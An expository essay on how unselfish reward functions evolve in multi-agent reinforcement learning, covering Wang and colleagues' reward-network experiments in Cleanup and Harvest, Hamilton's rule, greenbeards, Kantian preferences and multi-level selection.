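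In Harvest, new apples grow faster near other apples, and once a patch is bare, nothing grows there again. A player who leaves the last few apples on a patch protects the future harvest, but another player may take them. Cooperation thus means doing unrewarded work in Cleanup and leaving some apples unpicked in Harvest.

Wang and colleagues call these games intertemporal social dilemmas because selfish actions bring immediate benefits and harm the group later. The delay would be a problem even without the conflict of interest. Agents discount future rewards, so a loss hundreds of steps ahead barely affects what they learn, even if they will bear it themselves.

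### The reward network

The policy network passes the image through a small convolutional layer, which picks out local patterns, then through two layers of 32 units and a memory of 128 units. The memory also receives the agent's last action and its last extrinsic and intrinsic rewards. The network outputs a probability for each action and separate estimates of future extrinsic and intrinsic reward.

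Agents learn from the sum of their extrinsic reward and an intrinsic reward u, which comes from a reward network with two hidden nodes:

u = v₁ max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ max(0, w₂·f + b₂).

Here f is a list of five numbers, one for each player, with the agent's own number first. Each node multiplies these numbers by its five weights w, adds up the results and a constant b, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The sign of v determines whether that output counts as a reward or a punishment. Evolution can change 14 numbers in all.

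In the backward-looking version, f contains a fading record of each player's points:

e(t) = 0.975 e(t − 1) + r(t).

Eating an apple adds 1 to the record of recent points, and half of that is gone after 27 steps. The record is useful because players earn points at different times. A player who cleans now may not see others eat until later, when it is already taking other actions.

The record also amplifies the effect of small weights. Suppose a node is active and the product of w and v for some other player is 0.1. When that player eats an apple, the agent's reward goes up by 0.1 immediately, by 0.0975 on the next step, and so on. The total is about 4, which is four times the 1 point the agent would get directly for eating an apple itself.

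In the forward-looking version, f contains each player's current estimate of its own future extrinsic reward. An agent then responds to the others' predicted rewards rather than their past ones.

### The training loop

Wang and colleagues trained a population of 50 agents in 500 parallel copies of a game, so each agent was playing about 50 games at any moment. In the version with shared rewards, there is a separate population of reward networks, and training works as follows:

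1. For each episode, the algorithm draws five policy networks and one reward network at random. All five players learn from that reward network.
2. The players act for 1,000 steps. At each step, the algorithm updates the five numbers in f and calculates every player's intrinsic reward.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts each policy network to increase its player's total reward, using stretches of experience up to 100 steps long.
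4. The fitness score of each policy network moves 0.1% of the way towards its player's extrinsic return for the episode. The score of the reward network moves 0.1% of the way towards the sum of all five returns.
5. After a burn-in of four million agent steps, networks with high scores can replace those with low scores, but only within their own population. Mutation, at a rate of 0.1, shifts reward-network parameters up or down by 0.1. It changes the learning rate and the strength of random exploration by 20%.

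The scores change so slowly that they reflect roughly the last thousand episodes. After four million steps, or 4,000 episodes for an agent, a score's starting value has a weight of less than 2%.

Policy networks still compete on individual return, so a policy that exploits its group will be copied more often than its victims' policies. Only the reward networks have to benefit the whole group, and they have to do so with many different policies, since each episode brings a new combination.

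In the version with individual rewards, every agent has its own reward network, which evolves according to that agent's own return.

### Comparing the conditions

Without a reward network, the five players together earned about 0 points per episode in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. Wang and colleagues plot the other returns as curves, which they describe relative to these baselines. The results for the backward-looking version are as follows:

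| Reward network | Matching | Score that selects rewards | Return in Cleanup | Return in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | None | 0 | 400 |
| Individual | Random | Own return | No better | Moderately better |
| None | By cooperativeness | None | No better | No better |
| Individual | By cooperativeness | Own return | Very high | Very high |
| Shared | Random | Group return | Very high | Very high |

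Players in Harvest get a return of 400 if they all pick apples as fast as they can. The learning rates and exploration settings of these baseline agents already evolved during training, so tuning the learning algorithm is not enough to solve either game.

Adding individual reward networks under random matching tests whether the ability to value each other's success was all that agents lacked. Agents now had full information about the other players' points and a reward that could value them, but this made no difference in Cleanup. Wang and colleagues conclude that individual networks tend to evolve to be selfish, as one would expect from the hand-run donation game.

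The moderate gain in Harvest need not reflect concern for others. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, an evolved reward helped a solitary agent overcome its own limits. A reward that partly offsets heavy discounting could do the same in Harvest, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

Assortative matching ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped agents of similar rank. In Cleanup, the measure of cooperativeness was the number of steps an agent had spent cleaning in its last episode. In Harvest, it was how far the agent's return fell below the average of all players. The Harvest measure is crude, because an agent can also fall below average by foraging poorly or getting tagged. In both games the algorithm took the measure directly from the simulation, so agents could not fake a reputation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such honest signals are usually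 unavailable.

Assortative matching did not help agents without a reward network, probably because their learning works against it. Grouping may help an agent that cleans a lot leave more copies, but those copies keep learning only from their own apples, and cleaning yields none. An inherited reward for cleaning or for its results would make learning reinforce the behaviour instead of eroding it. This fits the high returns of agents that had both assortative matching and individual reward networks.

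These four conditions cover every combination of the two factors, so they show that cooperation required both the reward network and the matching. The experiment compared only random matching with ranking, so it did not address how strong the matching needs to be.

Shared networks did as well in randomly formed groups as individual networks did with assortative matching. They also did as well as a hand-designed reward for inequality aversion. So agents do not need to recognise cooperators to solve these games. Sharing alone may not explain this success, because the shared networks were also selected by group return and evolved separately from the policies. Wang and colleagues did not vary these features one at a time.

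The forward-looking version also beat the baseline when players shared a reward network, but it was less stable than the backward-looking version and generally did worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the forward-looking reward helps little until agents have learned to predict their own returns. Performance became very high when the researchers let learning signals pass between agents through these predictions, but they did not pursue this further because it centralises training and makes it less like anything in biology.

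### How the players behaved

Total return can hide large differences between players, so Wang and colleagues also measured equality. They defined it as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so it equals 1 when all players earn the same. In Harvest, equality was very high with the backward-looking shared network and lower with the forward-looking one. In Cleanup, equality fluctuated during training and tended to be lower, even when the group did well.

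This fits how the games work. In Harvest, everyone can hold back to the same extent, but in Cleanup, a group can do well if two players clean all the time while the other three eat. If those three earn equal amounts and the cleaners earn nothing, equality is only 0.6. Selecting reward networks for the group's total does not discourage this arrangement.

Players in Harvest tagged each other more often with individual or forward-looking networks than with the backward-looking shared network. Tagging was much rarer in Cleanup. Each tag takes 51 points from the group, so eight tags would cancel the baseline return of 400. Part of the shared network's advantage in Harvest therefore came from less tagging, and the returns alone do not show how much came from careful picking.

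The sustainability measure gives more direct evidence of restraint. It is the average time step at which players received positive rewards, so a player who eats steadily throughout an episode scores about 500. In Harvest, players without a reward network ate apples very early, while those with reward networks spread their eating over a much longer period.

### What the evolved weights suggest

Wang and colleagues examined the final backward-looking shared networks to see what preference had evolved. In Cleanup, one of the two v weights was close to zero, so only one node mattered. They interpret this as a simple preference in which players find it rewarding when others receive rewards. Such players have a reason to clean, because cleaning leads to more apples for everyone.

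In Harvest, both v weights were large but had opposite signs. The same preference for others' success would be risky here because it would also reward players when the group strips the trees. Wang and colleagues suggest that Harvest needed a more complex reward to keep others from over-exploiting the apples.

An example with invented numbers shows how two opposing nodes could do this. Let S be a weighted total of everyone's recent points, and let both nodes receive it. The first has v = 1 and b = 0, and the second has v = −2 and b = −10. While S is below 10, only the first node is active and the intrinsic reward equals S. Above 10, the second node subtracts twice the excess:

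| Recent points, S | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic reward | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −5 |

A player with this reward likes the group to eat at a moderate rate and dislikes it when the group eats faster.

The first-layer weights w were positive but otherwise seemed arbitrary. Wang and colleagues attribute this to random matching, since any co-player could occupy a given position in f. That explains the weights for the four co-players, but the first position always belongs to the agent itself, so selection could have given it a distinctive weight.

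The size of v also means little on its own, because doubling a node's w and b while halving its v leaves the reward unchanged. The difference in signs is more informative. A direct test would be to alter the weights, train new agents and see whether behaviour changes as the interpretation predicts, but Wang and colleagues report no such experiment.

### Limits of the experiment

The agents know each other's rewards perfectly, even those of players outside their field of view. Wang and colleagues suggest adding noise to this information or replacing it with local signals, such as a smile or a frown, which would also allow for deception.

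The policy network receives the agent's last intrinsic reward as an input, which also gives the agent some information about how the others are doing. An agent could use this information to decide when to clean, even if it did not care about the others. Individual reward networks failed in Cleanup under random matching, which shows that access to this information was not sufficient, but a fairer control would give agents the information without adding it to their reward.

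Because policy weights are copied, it is also unclear what a new agent could learn from the final reward network. The shaded error bands in the plots show variation among the agents of a population, not how often evolution would produce the same result if rerun.

With only two games, it is hard to know whether the evolved rewards differ because of a general distinction between providing a public good and conserving a shared resource. Each game had its own evolutionary run, and a population that faced both might have evolved a compromise between the two rewards.

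### What has followed

No one appears to have published a direct replication, although Vinitsky and colleagues released open-source versions of the games in 2019. *Kindness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses these versions. Later researchers have mostly adopted parts of the design, and few let rewards evolve.

Some of the same researchers later studied differences between players. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave agents different degrees of concern for others and found that mixed populations tended to produce policies that performed and generalised well. A later DeepMind overview, *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), raises the possibility that evolution selects for such variety. In the shared-network design, by contrast, players in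 the same episode cannot have different rewards.

Other work also sets the social reward by hand. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) gives agents artificial genotypes and has them value each other's rewards according to genetic similarity. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines altruism and fairness in a reward based on psychological models of human behaviour.

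*Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) comes closer to the shared reward networks. Its agents play Harvest and learn from one reward model, which is trained on scores for whole episodes. Changing the score steered groups towards sustainability, equality or peace. Like Wang and colleagues' design, the method turns an evaluation of the group's long-term outcome into immediate rewards for individuals, but it trains the reward model instead of evolving it. It has so far been tried only in Harvest.

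Researchers have continued to evolve rewards outside social dilemmas. In *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021) trained an agent to play the video game Pong with rewards of 0 or 1, depending on whether the ball was behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles or behind the agent's own. They selected rewards for three goals. For winning, the surviving reward was 1 only when the ball was behind the opponent's paddle. For cooperation, which meant keeping the ball in play, it was 1 there and between the paddles. For losing, it was 0 everywhere, so the agent had nothing to learn from. There were only eight possible rewards, and the researchers chose the goals, so the experiment does not show whether cooperation can survive competition from free-riders.

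Selection can also act on parts of a learner other than its reward. In *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* (2024), Q-learners play a public goods game, and their level of exploration evolves.

### Language models that search for cooperative programs

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used large language models to write and revise programs for agents. *PolicyEvolve* (2025) uses them to write policies for competitive games, and adds a new policy to its main pool once it wins more than 60% of its games against that pool. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) searches for rules of behaviour instead. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) and *GARDEN* (2026), language models write reward functions, but for teams that share a goal.

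*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), the work closest to Wang and colleagues' games, searches for policies. A language model wrote a Python program that controls all ten players in Cleanup or Gathering. In Gathering, players share apples that regrow on a timer and can temporarily remove rivals. The model revised the program three times, each time using the results of the latest test. The program can read the full state of the game and give each player a different role.

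In Cleanup, programs scored higher when the model writing them saw measures such as equality and sustainability as well as the average score. Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs earned 2.75 points per step for the group with the extra measures and 1.79 without them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's earned 1.37 and 1.14. Gallego explains that a low score in Cleanup can mean either too little cleaning or too much, and the extra measures help the model tell which. They made little difference in Gathering, where a low score does not have this ambiguity. Each figure comes from only three independent runs, and the Cleanup results varied widely.

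Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, added a second level of search. A coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the instructions, feedback and helper functions that the program-writing model received, and kept the changes that improved a chosen score. In some runs this was the group's total, and in others it was the return of the worst-off player. These are the averages for Cleanup:

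| Model writing the programs | Score to improve | Group points per step | Equality | Points of worst-off player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Starting set-up | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Group total | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Worst-off player | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Starting set-up | 0.86 | −0.02 | −151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Group total | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
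| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Worst-off player | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

When the target was the group's total return, the search produced programs in which some players always cleaned. Players lose a point for cleaning in this version of the game, so those players had negative returns. When the target was the worst-off player's return, three of the four runs produced schedules in which players took turns cleaning. In the fourth, all players switched together between cleaning and eating, depending on the amount of waste. With Gemini, targeting the worst-off player reduced the group's total return by only about 1%.

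This supports the idea that the low equality in Wang and colleagues' version of Cleanup was avoidable and came from selecting for the group's total reward. But the comparison is loose, because the two versions differ in the number of players and in how much reward a player loses by cleaning, and there were only two runs for each combination of model and target.

Gallego's search evolves programs rather than rewards. As Gallego points out, one program controls every player, so the individual dilemma disappears and only a coordination problem remains. A player cannot learn to stop cleaning when its turn comes, and a free-riding variant cannot spread within the group. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, each policy learned separately and competed to be copied based on its own return, so cooperation had to persist under both learning and selection.

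## How much must like meet like for unselfish rewards to spread?

In Cleanup and Harvest, individually evolved rewards did very well only under assortative matching, but Wang and colleagues' experiment did not establish how much assortment is needed. For simple games, W. D. Hamilton published an answer in 1964, now called Hamilton's rule. A helping trait spreads when rb > c, where b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the helper and r is their relatedness.

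### From a covariance to Hamilton's rule

The rule follows from an equation that George Price published in 1970, as van Veelen (2025) shows in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*. Let p be 1 for an agent that helps and 0 for one that does not, and let q be the same number for its partner. An agent with fitness F leaves F copies of itself, so the average of p in the next generation is E[Fp]/E[F]. Subtracting the current average gives

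change in average p = Cov(F, p)/E[F].

A trait therefore spreads when its carriers have above-average fitness, for whatever reason. Now suppose that helping lowers an agent's own fitness by c and raises its partner's by b. Apart from chance, F equals a constant − cp + bq, so

Cov(F, p) = −c Var(p) + b Cov(p, q) = (rb − c) Var(p), where r = Cov(p, q)/Var(p).

The variance is positive as long as the population contains both types, so helping spreads exactly when rb > c.

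Relatedness in this sense is the slope of a regression line that predicts the partner's trait from one's own. When p is 0 or 1, the slope is the share of helpers among helpers' partners minus the share of helpers among non-helpers' partners. If these shares are 70% and 30%, r is 0.4. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, helping spreads when r exceeds one third, so it would spread here. For larger groups, *The causal meaning of Hamilton’s rule* (2016) gives the same derivation but replaces q with the average trait of an agent's partners.

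For agents that learn, p describes the learned behaviour, while the inherited trait is the reward. Assortment therefore helps a mutant only if the weight w it places on its partner's payoff exceeds one third. Mutations that raise w but leave it below one third don't change behaviour, so assortment doesn't help them spread.

### Random matching in a population of fifty

Wang and colleagues' population had 50 agents. Suppose that k of them help and that each agent meets one of the other 49 at random. A helper has k − 1 helpers among its possible partners, and a non-helper has k. Relatedness is then

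r = (k − 1)/49 − k/49 = −1/49,

whatever the value of k.

With b = 3 and c = 1, rb − c is −1.06. A larger benefit makes the result worse, since everyone except the helper can receive it. In the hand-run generation of ten agents, r was −1/9 and rb − c was −1.33, which matches the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors in that generation. In a very large population, r approaches zero and helpers trail by only c.

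Negative relatedness gives spite a small advantage. In the population of 50, a trait that reduced its carrier's fitness by c would spread if it reduced the partner's by more than 49c.

Selection under random matching therefore removes any reward that makes agents help others at a net loss to themselves. This fits the failure of individual reward networks in Cleanup, although the benefits of cleaning do not add up as simply as those in the donation game.

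### Where assortment comes from

Relatives resemble each other because they inherit copies of the same genes. In species with two parents, r is on average 1/2 between full siblings and 1/8 between first cousins. With b = 3 and c = 1, selection favours helping a sibling but not a cousin. It would favour helping a cousin only if b were greater than 8.

Under limited dispersal, animals rarely move far from where they were born. Their neighbours tend to be kin, so help often reaches relatives even if the helper can't recognise them. But neighbours also compete: if an area supports a fixed number of adults, each additional survivor takes a place from another individual, often a relative. In the simplest models, this competition completely cancels the advantage of helping neighbours.

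Competition among relatives can also favour leaving home. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) describes a model in which each offspring either stays in its birthplace or leaves for a random new one, and a fraction μ of those that leave die on the way. If each place has a single asexual parent, all the offspring born there are clones, and selection favours leaving with probability 1/(1 + μ). This probability is two-thirds even if half of the leavers die, because each departure frees space for a clone. Dispersal can therefore evolve too, which changes how often relatives meet.

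Partner choice can create assortment without any kinship. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) analysed selfish learners in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*. Their agents play the donation game, with c added to every payoff, and keep the same partner for the next round only if both cooperated. Otherwise they get a new partner at random. In episodes of two rounds, learning on average increases cooperation if

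bV > 2c,

where V is the variance in how often members of the population cooperate. If everyone cooperates equally often, V is zero and a new partner is no worse than the old one, so keeping a partner has no value. Since V cannot exceed 1/4, b must be more than eight times c, but longer episodes relax this requirement.

In simulations with 1,000 agents, b = 3 and c = 0.1, the population split into a cooperative cluster and a defecting one. This could happen even when all agents started by cooperating half the time, if the learning rate was high enough for chance experiences to make them differ. None of these agents had a social reward. Partner choice can therefore make an unselfish reward unnecessary, since it sorts agents by their behavior, regardless of motive.

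The last source of assortment is a greenbeard, a trait that marks its carriers and makes them help one another, even if they are otherwise unrelated. The name comes from Richard Dawkins's example of a gene that marks its carriers with a green beard. As long as every agent with the mark helps, all the help goes to other helpers, so the trait spreads whenever b > c.

A false signal breaks this arrangement. Suppose that half of a large population are true greenbeards, 10% have the beard but help nobody, and 40% have no beard. With random pairing, b = 3 and c = 1, the average payoffs are as follows:

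| Type | Help received | Cost of helping | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| True greenbeard | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| False greenbeard | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| No beard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bearded agents play the original donation game with random partners among themselves, so the false greenbeards outcompete the true ones. Once false greenbeards are more than twice as common as true ones, the true ones do worse than agents without beards. Helping disappears, and a beard no longer predicts who will help.

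The same could happen to a reward network that valued only the payoffs of marked partners. If separate genes controlled the mark and the reward, a single mutation could remove the concern for others and leave the mark in place. Kinship based on location is safer because there is no signal to copy. *Evil green beards* (2014), by van Veelen, García and Traulsen, is about populations in which individuals instead use marks to withhold cooperation.

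### The weight that evolves when preferences are hidden

The joint project from the theory of preference evolution allows a more precise prediction than the donation game does about the weight a player puts on its partner's payoff. A player who puts in effort x while its partner puts in y gets x + kxy − x²/2. With random pairing and hidden preferences, the stable weight was zero. The next case keeps preferences hidden but gives players relatedness r.

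A mutation that raises a player's effort slightly has two effects on its carriers' payoff. Their own extra effort changes it at a rate of 1 + ky − x. Their partners' effort also rises, on average by r times as much, and this adds r × kx. Selection stops changing effort when the two effects sum to zero:

1 + ky − x + rkx = 0.

This is an example of Wild and West's general condition, in which a trait is in equilibrium when its effect on the actor plus r times its effect on the partner is zero. A player who maximises its own payoff plus a times its partner's, on the other hand, chooses its effort so that

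1 + ky − x + aky = 0.

When everyone has the same preference, x equals y. The two conditions then match if a = r, for any k other than zero. With k = 1/4, the results are as follows:

| Relatedness and stable weight | Effort | Payoff per player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | 0.889 |
| 1/4 | 1.455 | 0.926 |
| 1/2 | 1.600 | 0.960 |
| 1 | 2.000 | 1.000 |

Unlike the stable weight for visible preferences, this one does not depend on k.

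This calculation considers only small changes. For k = 1/4 no larger change in effort does better either, but in other games altruists with a = r can get stuck. In their 2013 paper *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull therefore considered a much wider range of preferences, again with hidden preferences and some degree of assortment. They found that selection favours players who maximise

(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × the payoff they would get if their partner acted as they do.

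The second part resembles Immanuel Kant's principle of acting only in ways one could want everyone to act. The stable value of κ equals the degree of assortment, which for relatives is r. Under some technical conditions, preferences that lead to different behaviour are unstable.

In the donation game, a Kantian player and an altruist behave identically, since each cooperates once its weight exceeds c/b. They differ in a coordination game where two players get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. Suppose that everyone currently chooses B:

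| Player | Value of choosing A | Value of choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist with weight a | 0 | 1 + a |
| Kantian with weight κ | 2κ | 1 |

The altruist stays with B however much it cares about its partner, because switching alone would hurt both of them. The Kantian switches if κ is above one half.

Selection works like the Kantian calculation. Rare mutants that choose A meet each other with probability r and earn 2r on average, while the residents earn 1. If r is above one half, the mutants spread, so a population of altruists with a = r that had settled on B would not be stable. An altruist treats its partner's choice as fixed, but with assortment an inherited change often affects both partners at once.

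Altruistic and Kantian preferences also require different information. Wang and colleagues' reward networks receive the players' actual or expected rewards, which is enough for altruism. Calculating a Kantian reward requires the payoff from an outcome that may not have happened, so an agent would have to know or learn the rules of the game.

### A test with robots

It is hard to measure b and c in nature. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) set them directly in a simulation of small two-wheeled robots. Eight robots shared an arena 50 cm across with eight food items, which they had to push to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep it, for a reward of c, or share it. If it shared, it received nothing and the other seven robots split a reward of b equally.

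A neural network controlled each robot's wheels and its decision to share food. The robots inherited all 33 connection weights, which were random in the first generation, and did not learn. Each population had 200 groups of eight robots and evolved for 500 generations. Robots reproduced in proportion to the points they got from food they kept and food others shared with them. Waibel and colleagues call this score inclusive fitness, but it is not weighted by relatedness, so relatedness could affect evolution only through the composition of the groups.

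They controlled the composition by cloning. In a group with seven copies of one robot and one of another, two randomly chosen members are clones in 42 of 56 ordered pairs, so r is about 0.75. The full set of groups was:

| Clones in each group | Relatedness |
|---|---|
| Eight unrelated robots | 0 |
| 3 + 3 + 2 | 0.25 |
| 6 + 1 + 1 | 0.54 |
| 7 + 1 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 1 |

Waibel and colleagues combined these five levels of relatedness with five ratios of c to b and ran 20 populations for each combination. Sharing became common when r was greater than c/b and rare when r was smaller. At the lowest ratio, 0.01, robots shared nearly everything at every positive level of relatedness but almost nothing when they were unrelated.

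When r equalled c/b, populations on average shared about half of their food, as they had at the start. They also differed from each other much more than in the other treatments, with a standardised variance of 0.204 compared with less than 0.02. We would expect this if selection was neutral and the level of sharing drifted at random.

The rule held even though these robots violated some of its usual assumptions. For example, many models assume that mutations have small effects, but in the two treatments that Waibel and colleagues examined, over 40% of test mutations changed foraging performance by more than a quarter. However, the value of sharing an item did not depend on how many other robots shared, so the experiment did not test the rule in games where the value of cooperating depends on what others do.

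*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016) reports a similar contrast in populations of 100 robots without memory. Robots that were always partnered with clones evolved to help often. Those with random partners helped less than they would have by accident, which means they actively avoided helping. But in both experiments selection acted directly on behaviour, so neither shows whether relatedness would produce an unselfish reward in robots that had to learn.

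### Rewards with relatedness built in

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* combines kinship with learning by including relatedness in the reward. An agent's reward is its own payoff plus h times its partner's, where h is the fraction of genes they share.

In one experiment, 64 Q-learners each had a different genotype of six genes with two variants per gene. They learned a separate response to each opponent and came to cooperate with those for whom h was greater than c/b. In another experiment, agents used the same response for everyone and lived in a network of eight communities, each with eight genetically identical members. They cooperated more when there were fewer links between communities and when b was large relative to c. They still cooperated somewhat without the genetic reward, but less.

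The threshold in the first experiment follows from the reward formula, because an agent that weights its partner's payoff by h gains hb − c in reward by cooperating. The agents don't reproduce and the formula never changes, so these experiments show what agents learn from such a reward but not whether it would evolve.

The formula also departs from Hamilton's rule, since h measures raw similarity, whereas r measures similarity relative to the population. In the population of 64, two random agents share half their genes, so h = 1/2 corresponds to r = 0. With b = 3 and c = 1, the two measures give different predictions for many pairs:

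| Genes shared | Other agents at this level | h | r | Learned from the reward | Favoured by selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 20 | 0.50 | 0 | cooperate | defect |
| 4 of 6 | 15 | 0.67 | 0.33 | cooperate | either |
| 5 of 6 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.67 | cooperate | cooperate |

The selection column assumes that agents inherit the tendency to help just as they inherit their other genes. Agents with this reward would cooperate with 41 of the 63 others, but Hamilton's rule clearly favours helping only 6 of them.

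*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) also uses raw similarity, but its agents can reproduce and die. At each step, an agent's reward is the sum of its genetic similarity to every living agent, including itself. When an agent dies, it receives a final reward for the copies of its genes that will survive it. Abrantes and colleagues kept this reward fixed because evolving one would require much more computation.

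In one grid world, five families of identical agents collected food and could attack each other. Agents could see whether others were kin. They first learned to attack everyone. As families grew, violence within them increased until agents learned to spare their relatives. Later, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill them and take their food.

These agents also maintained larger populations than agents whose policies came from a standard evolutionary algorithm, and drove those agents to extinction when the two kinds shared a world. In a second world, agents had two parents and 32 genes, which allowed 33 levels of similarity. A single policy shared by the agents learned to keep more of the founders' genes alive, even though agents had to approach potentially dangerous strangers to mate.

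A kin-weighted reward succeeded, so selection could plausibly favour one, but the experiments do not test whether it would. A test would let the weight on relatives' payoffs mutate and make fitness depend only on an agent's own offspring, as in the robot experiment.

### How general is the rule?

In 2010, Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson wrote that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". The following year, more than a hundred biologists responded that inclusive fitness is "as general as the genetical theory of natural selection itself". Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of b and c.

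Suppose that b = 3 and c = 1 as before, but two helpers who meet each get an extra 1. If r is 0.2, helpers spread once they make up more than a quarter of the population, because they then meet each other often enough to benefit from the extra payoff. Using only the original values of b and c would wrongly predict that helping never spreads, because rb is 0.6, which is less than c.

Many defenders of the rule define b and c differently. They fit a straight-line model to the fitness of everyone in the population and use its slopes as the benefit and the cost:

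| Share of helpers | Fitted b | Fitted c | rb − c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.23 | 0.77 | −0.12 |
| 25% | 3.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 50% | 3.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 3.77 | 0.23 | 0.52 |

With these definitions, the rule always gives the right direction of selection. But the cost of helping seems to fall from 0.77 to 0.23 as helpers become more common, even though the game has not changed.

Van Veelen's solution is to add a term for each way in which the traits affect fitness. In this example the condition becomes

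rb + [r + (1 − r)m]d > c,

where m is the share of helpers and d is the extra payoff. David Queller had proposed this version in 1985. Now b, c and d stay constant, and the formula gives the threshold of 25%. Without the extra payoff, it reduces to Hamilton's original rule.

Van Veelen argues that a rule can always get the direction of selection right without being informative. Even a rule with no social term does this if its c comes from a fitted model. He therefore considers it pointless to test whether the fitted version of Hamilton's rule holds, since it cannot fail, and criticises all twelve studies in a 2014 review for trying. The robot experiment largely avoids this problem because Waibel and colleagues set the payoffs before evolution began. However, they used additive payoffs, the case in which both sides agree that the original rule works.

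The paper's referees largely accepted the mathematics but questioned how new and how practical it was. One pointed out that field studies rarely estimate even b and c, and that comparing cooperation at different levels of relatedness still tests the core idea. Van Veelen agreed that his results may not affect such comparisons much. In the commentary *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, Allen (2025) adds that neither version predicts the outcome of selection when researchers fit it to a change they have already observed. He thinks the new version is useful because it describes the interaction with meaningful numbers.

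Wild and West also defend inclusive fitness against a proposal by Fromhage and colleagues to replace it with "folk inclusive fitness", which includes the effects an individual receives from others. In one example, an individual can raise two offspring only if its partner helps. Fromhage and Jennions read Hamilton's definition as excluding these offspring from the parent's total, which would make helping look better than reproducing at any positive r. Wild and West respond that the definition removes only departures from the average social environment. Every parent in this species has a helper, so the two offspring count, and reproducing adds 2 to inclusive fitness while helping adds 2r.

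They also warn against crediting the same offspring to both the parent and the helper. The inclusive rewards for Q-learners do something similar by adding a partner's entire payoff, including the part the agent did not cause. This does not distort learning in a one-shot game, because only the part that depends on the agent's action affects which action looks better. It would matter if researchers used this total as a fitness score.

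The dispute means that games such as Cleanup may have no single level of assortment at which unselfish rewards start to spread. Once two players keep the water clean, a third cleaner adds little. In the two-player example, an extra payoff of −1 represents this redundancy. With r = 0.6, b = 3 and c = 1, a rare unselfish reward would then spread only until helpers make up half of the population, leaving a stable mixture of helpers and free-riders.

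## When does competition between groups outweigh free-riding within them?

Biologists can describe assortment in terms of groups instead of relatedness. Free-riders do better than cooperators within any group, but groups with many cooperators produce more offspring than groups with few. Multi-level selection theory splits evolutionary change into these two parts. Cooperation spreads when the advantage of cooperative groups outweighs the advantage of free-riders within groups.

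### Two groups of ten

Suppose twenty agents live in two groups of ten. One group has eight cooperators and the other has two. Every agent has a baseline fitness of 10. Each cooperator gives up 1 unit of fitness and creates a benefit of 5 units, which all ten members of its group share equally.

The agents may have learned this behaviour from an inherited reward. After getting back its own share, a cooperator loses 0.5 while the other nine gain 4.5 between them. An agent whose reward is its own payoff plus w times the others' payoffs therefore learns to cooperate if w is above 1/9. One generation looks like this:

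| | Group with 8 cooperators | Group with 2 cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit each member receives | 4 | 1 |
| Fitness of a cooperator | 13 | 10 |
| Fitness of a free-rider | 14 | 11 |
| Offspring of cooperators | 104 | 20 |
| All offspring | 132 | 108 |
| Share of cooperators before | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cooperators after | 78.8% | 18.5% |

Cooperators become rarer in both groups, yet their overall share rises from 50% to 51.7% (124 out of 240), because the more cooperative group produces 55% of the next generation and now counts for more in the average. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

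### Price's equation with two levels

The earlier derivation of Hamilton's rule used a short form of Price's equation, which assumes that offspring are exact copies of their parents. The full equation also allows offspring to differ, so it works for groups, whose composition changes as their members reproduce. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives the full equation step by step.

Let p be the share of cooperators in a group and Δp the change in that share over one generation. Let w be the group's average fitness divided by the average for the whole population. If all groups start at the same size, w averages 1, and each group contributes to the next generation in proportion to its w. The new average share of cooperators is then E[w(p + Δp)], where E averages over groups. Subtracting the old average gives

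change in average p = E[wp] − E[p] + E[wΔp] = Cov(w, p) + E[wΔp].

The last step works because E[w] = 1. *The Price Equation Program* interprets the first term as the change caused by selection between groups and the second as that caused by selection between individuals within groups.

In the example, w is 1.1 for one group and 0.9 for the other. The first term is 0.030 and the second is −0.013, and they add up to the rise of 1.7 percentage points. Multiplying both terms and their sum by the average fitness of 12 gives rounder numbers: 0.36 between groups, −0.16 within them and 0.20 in total.

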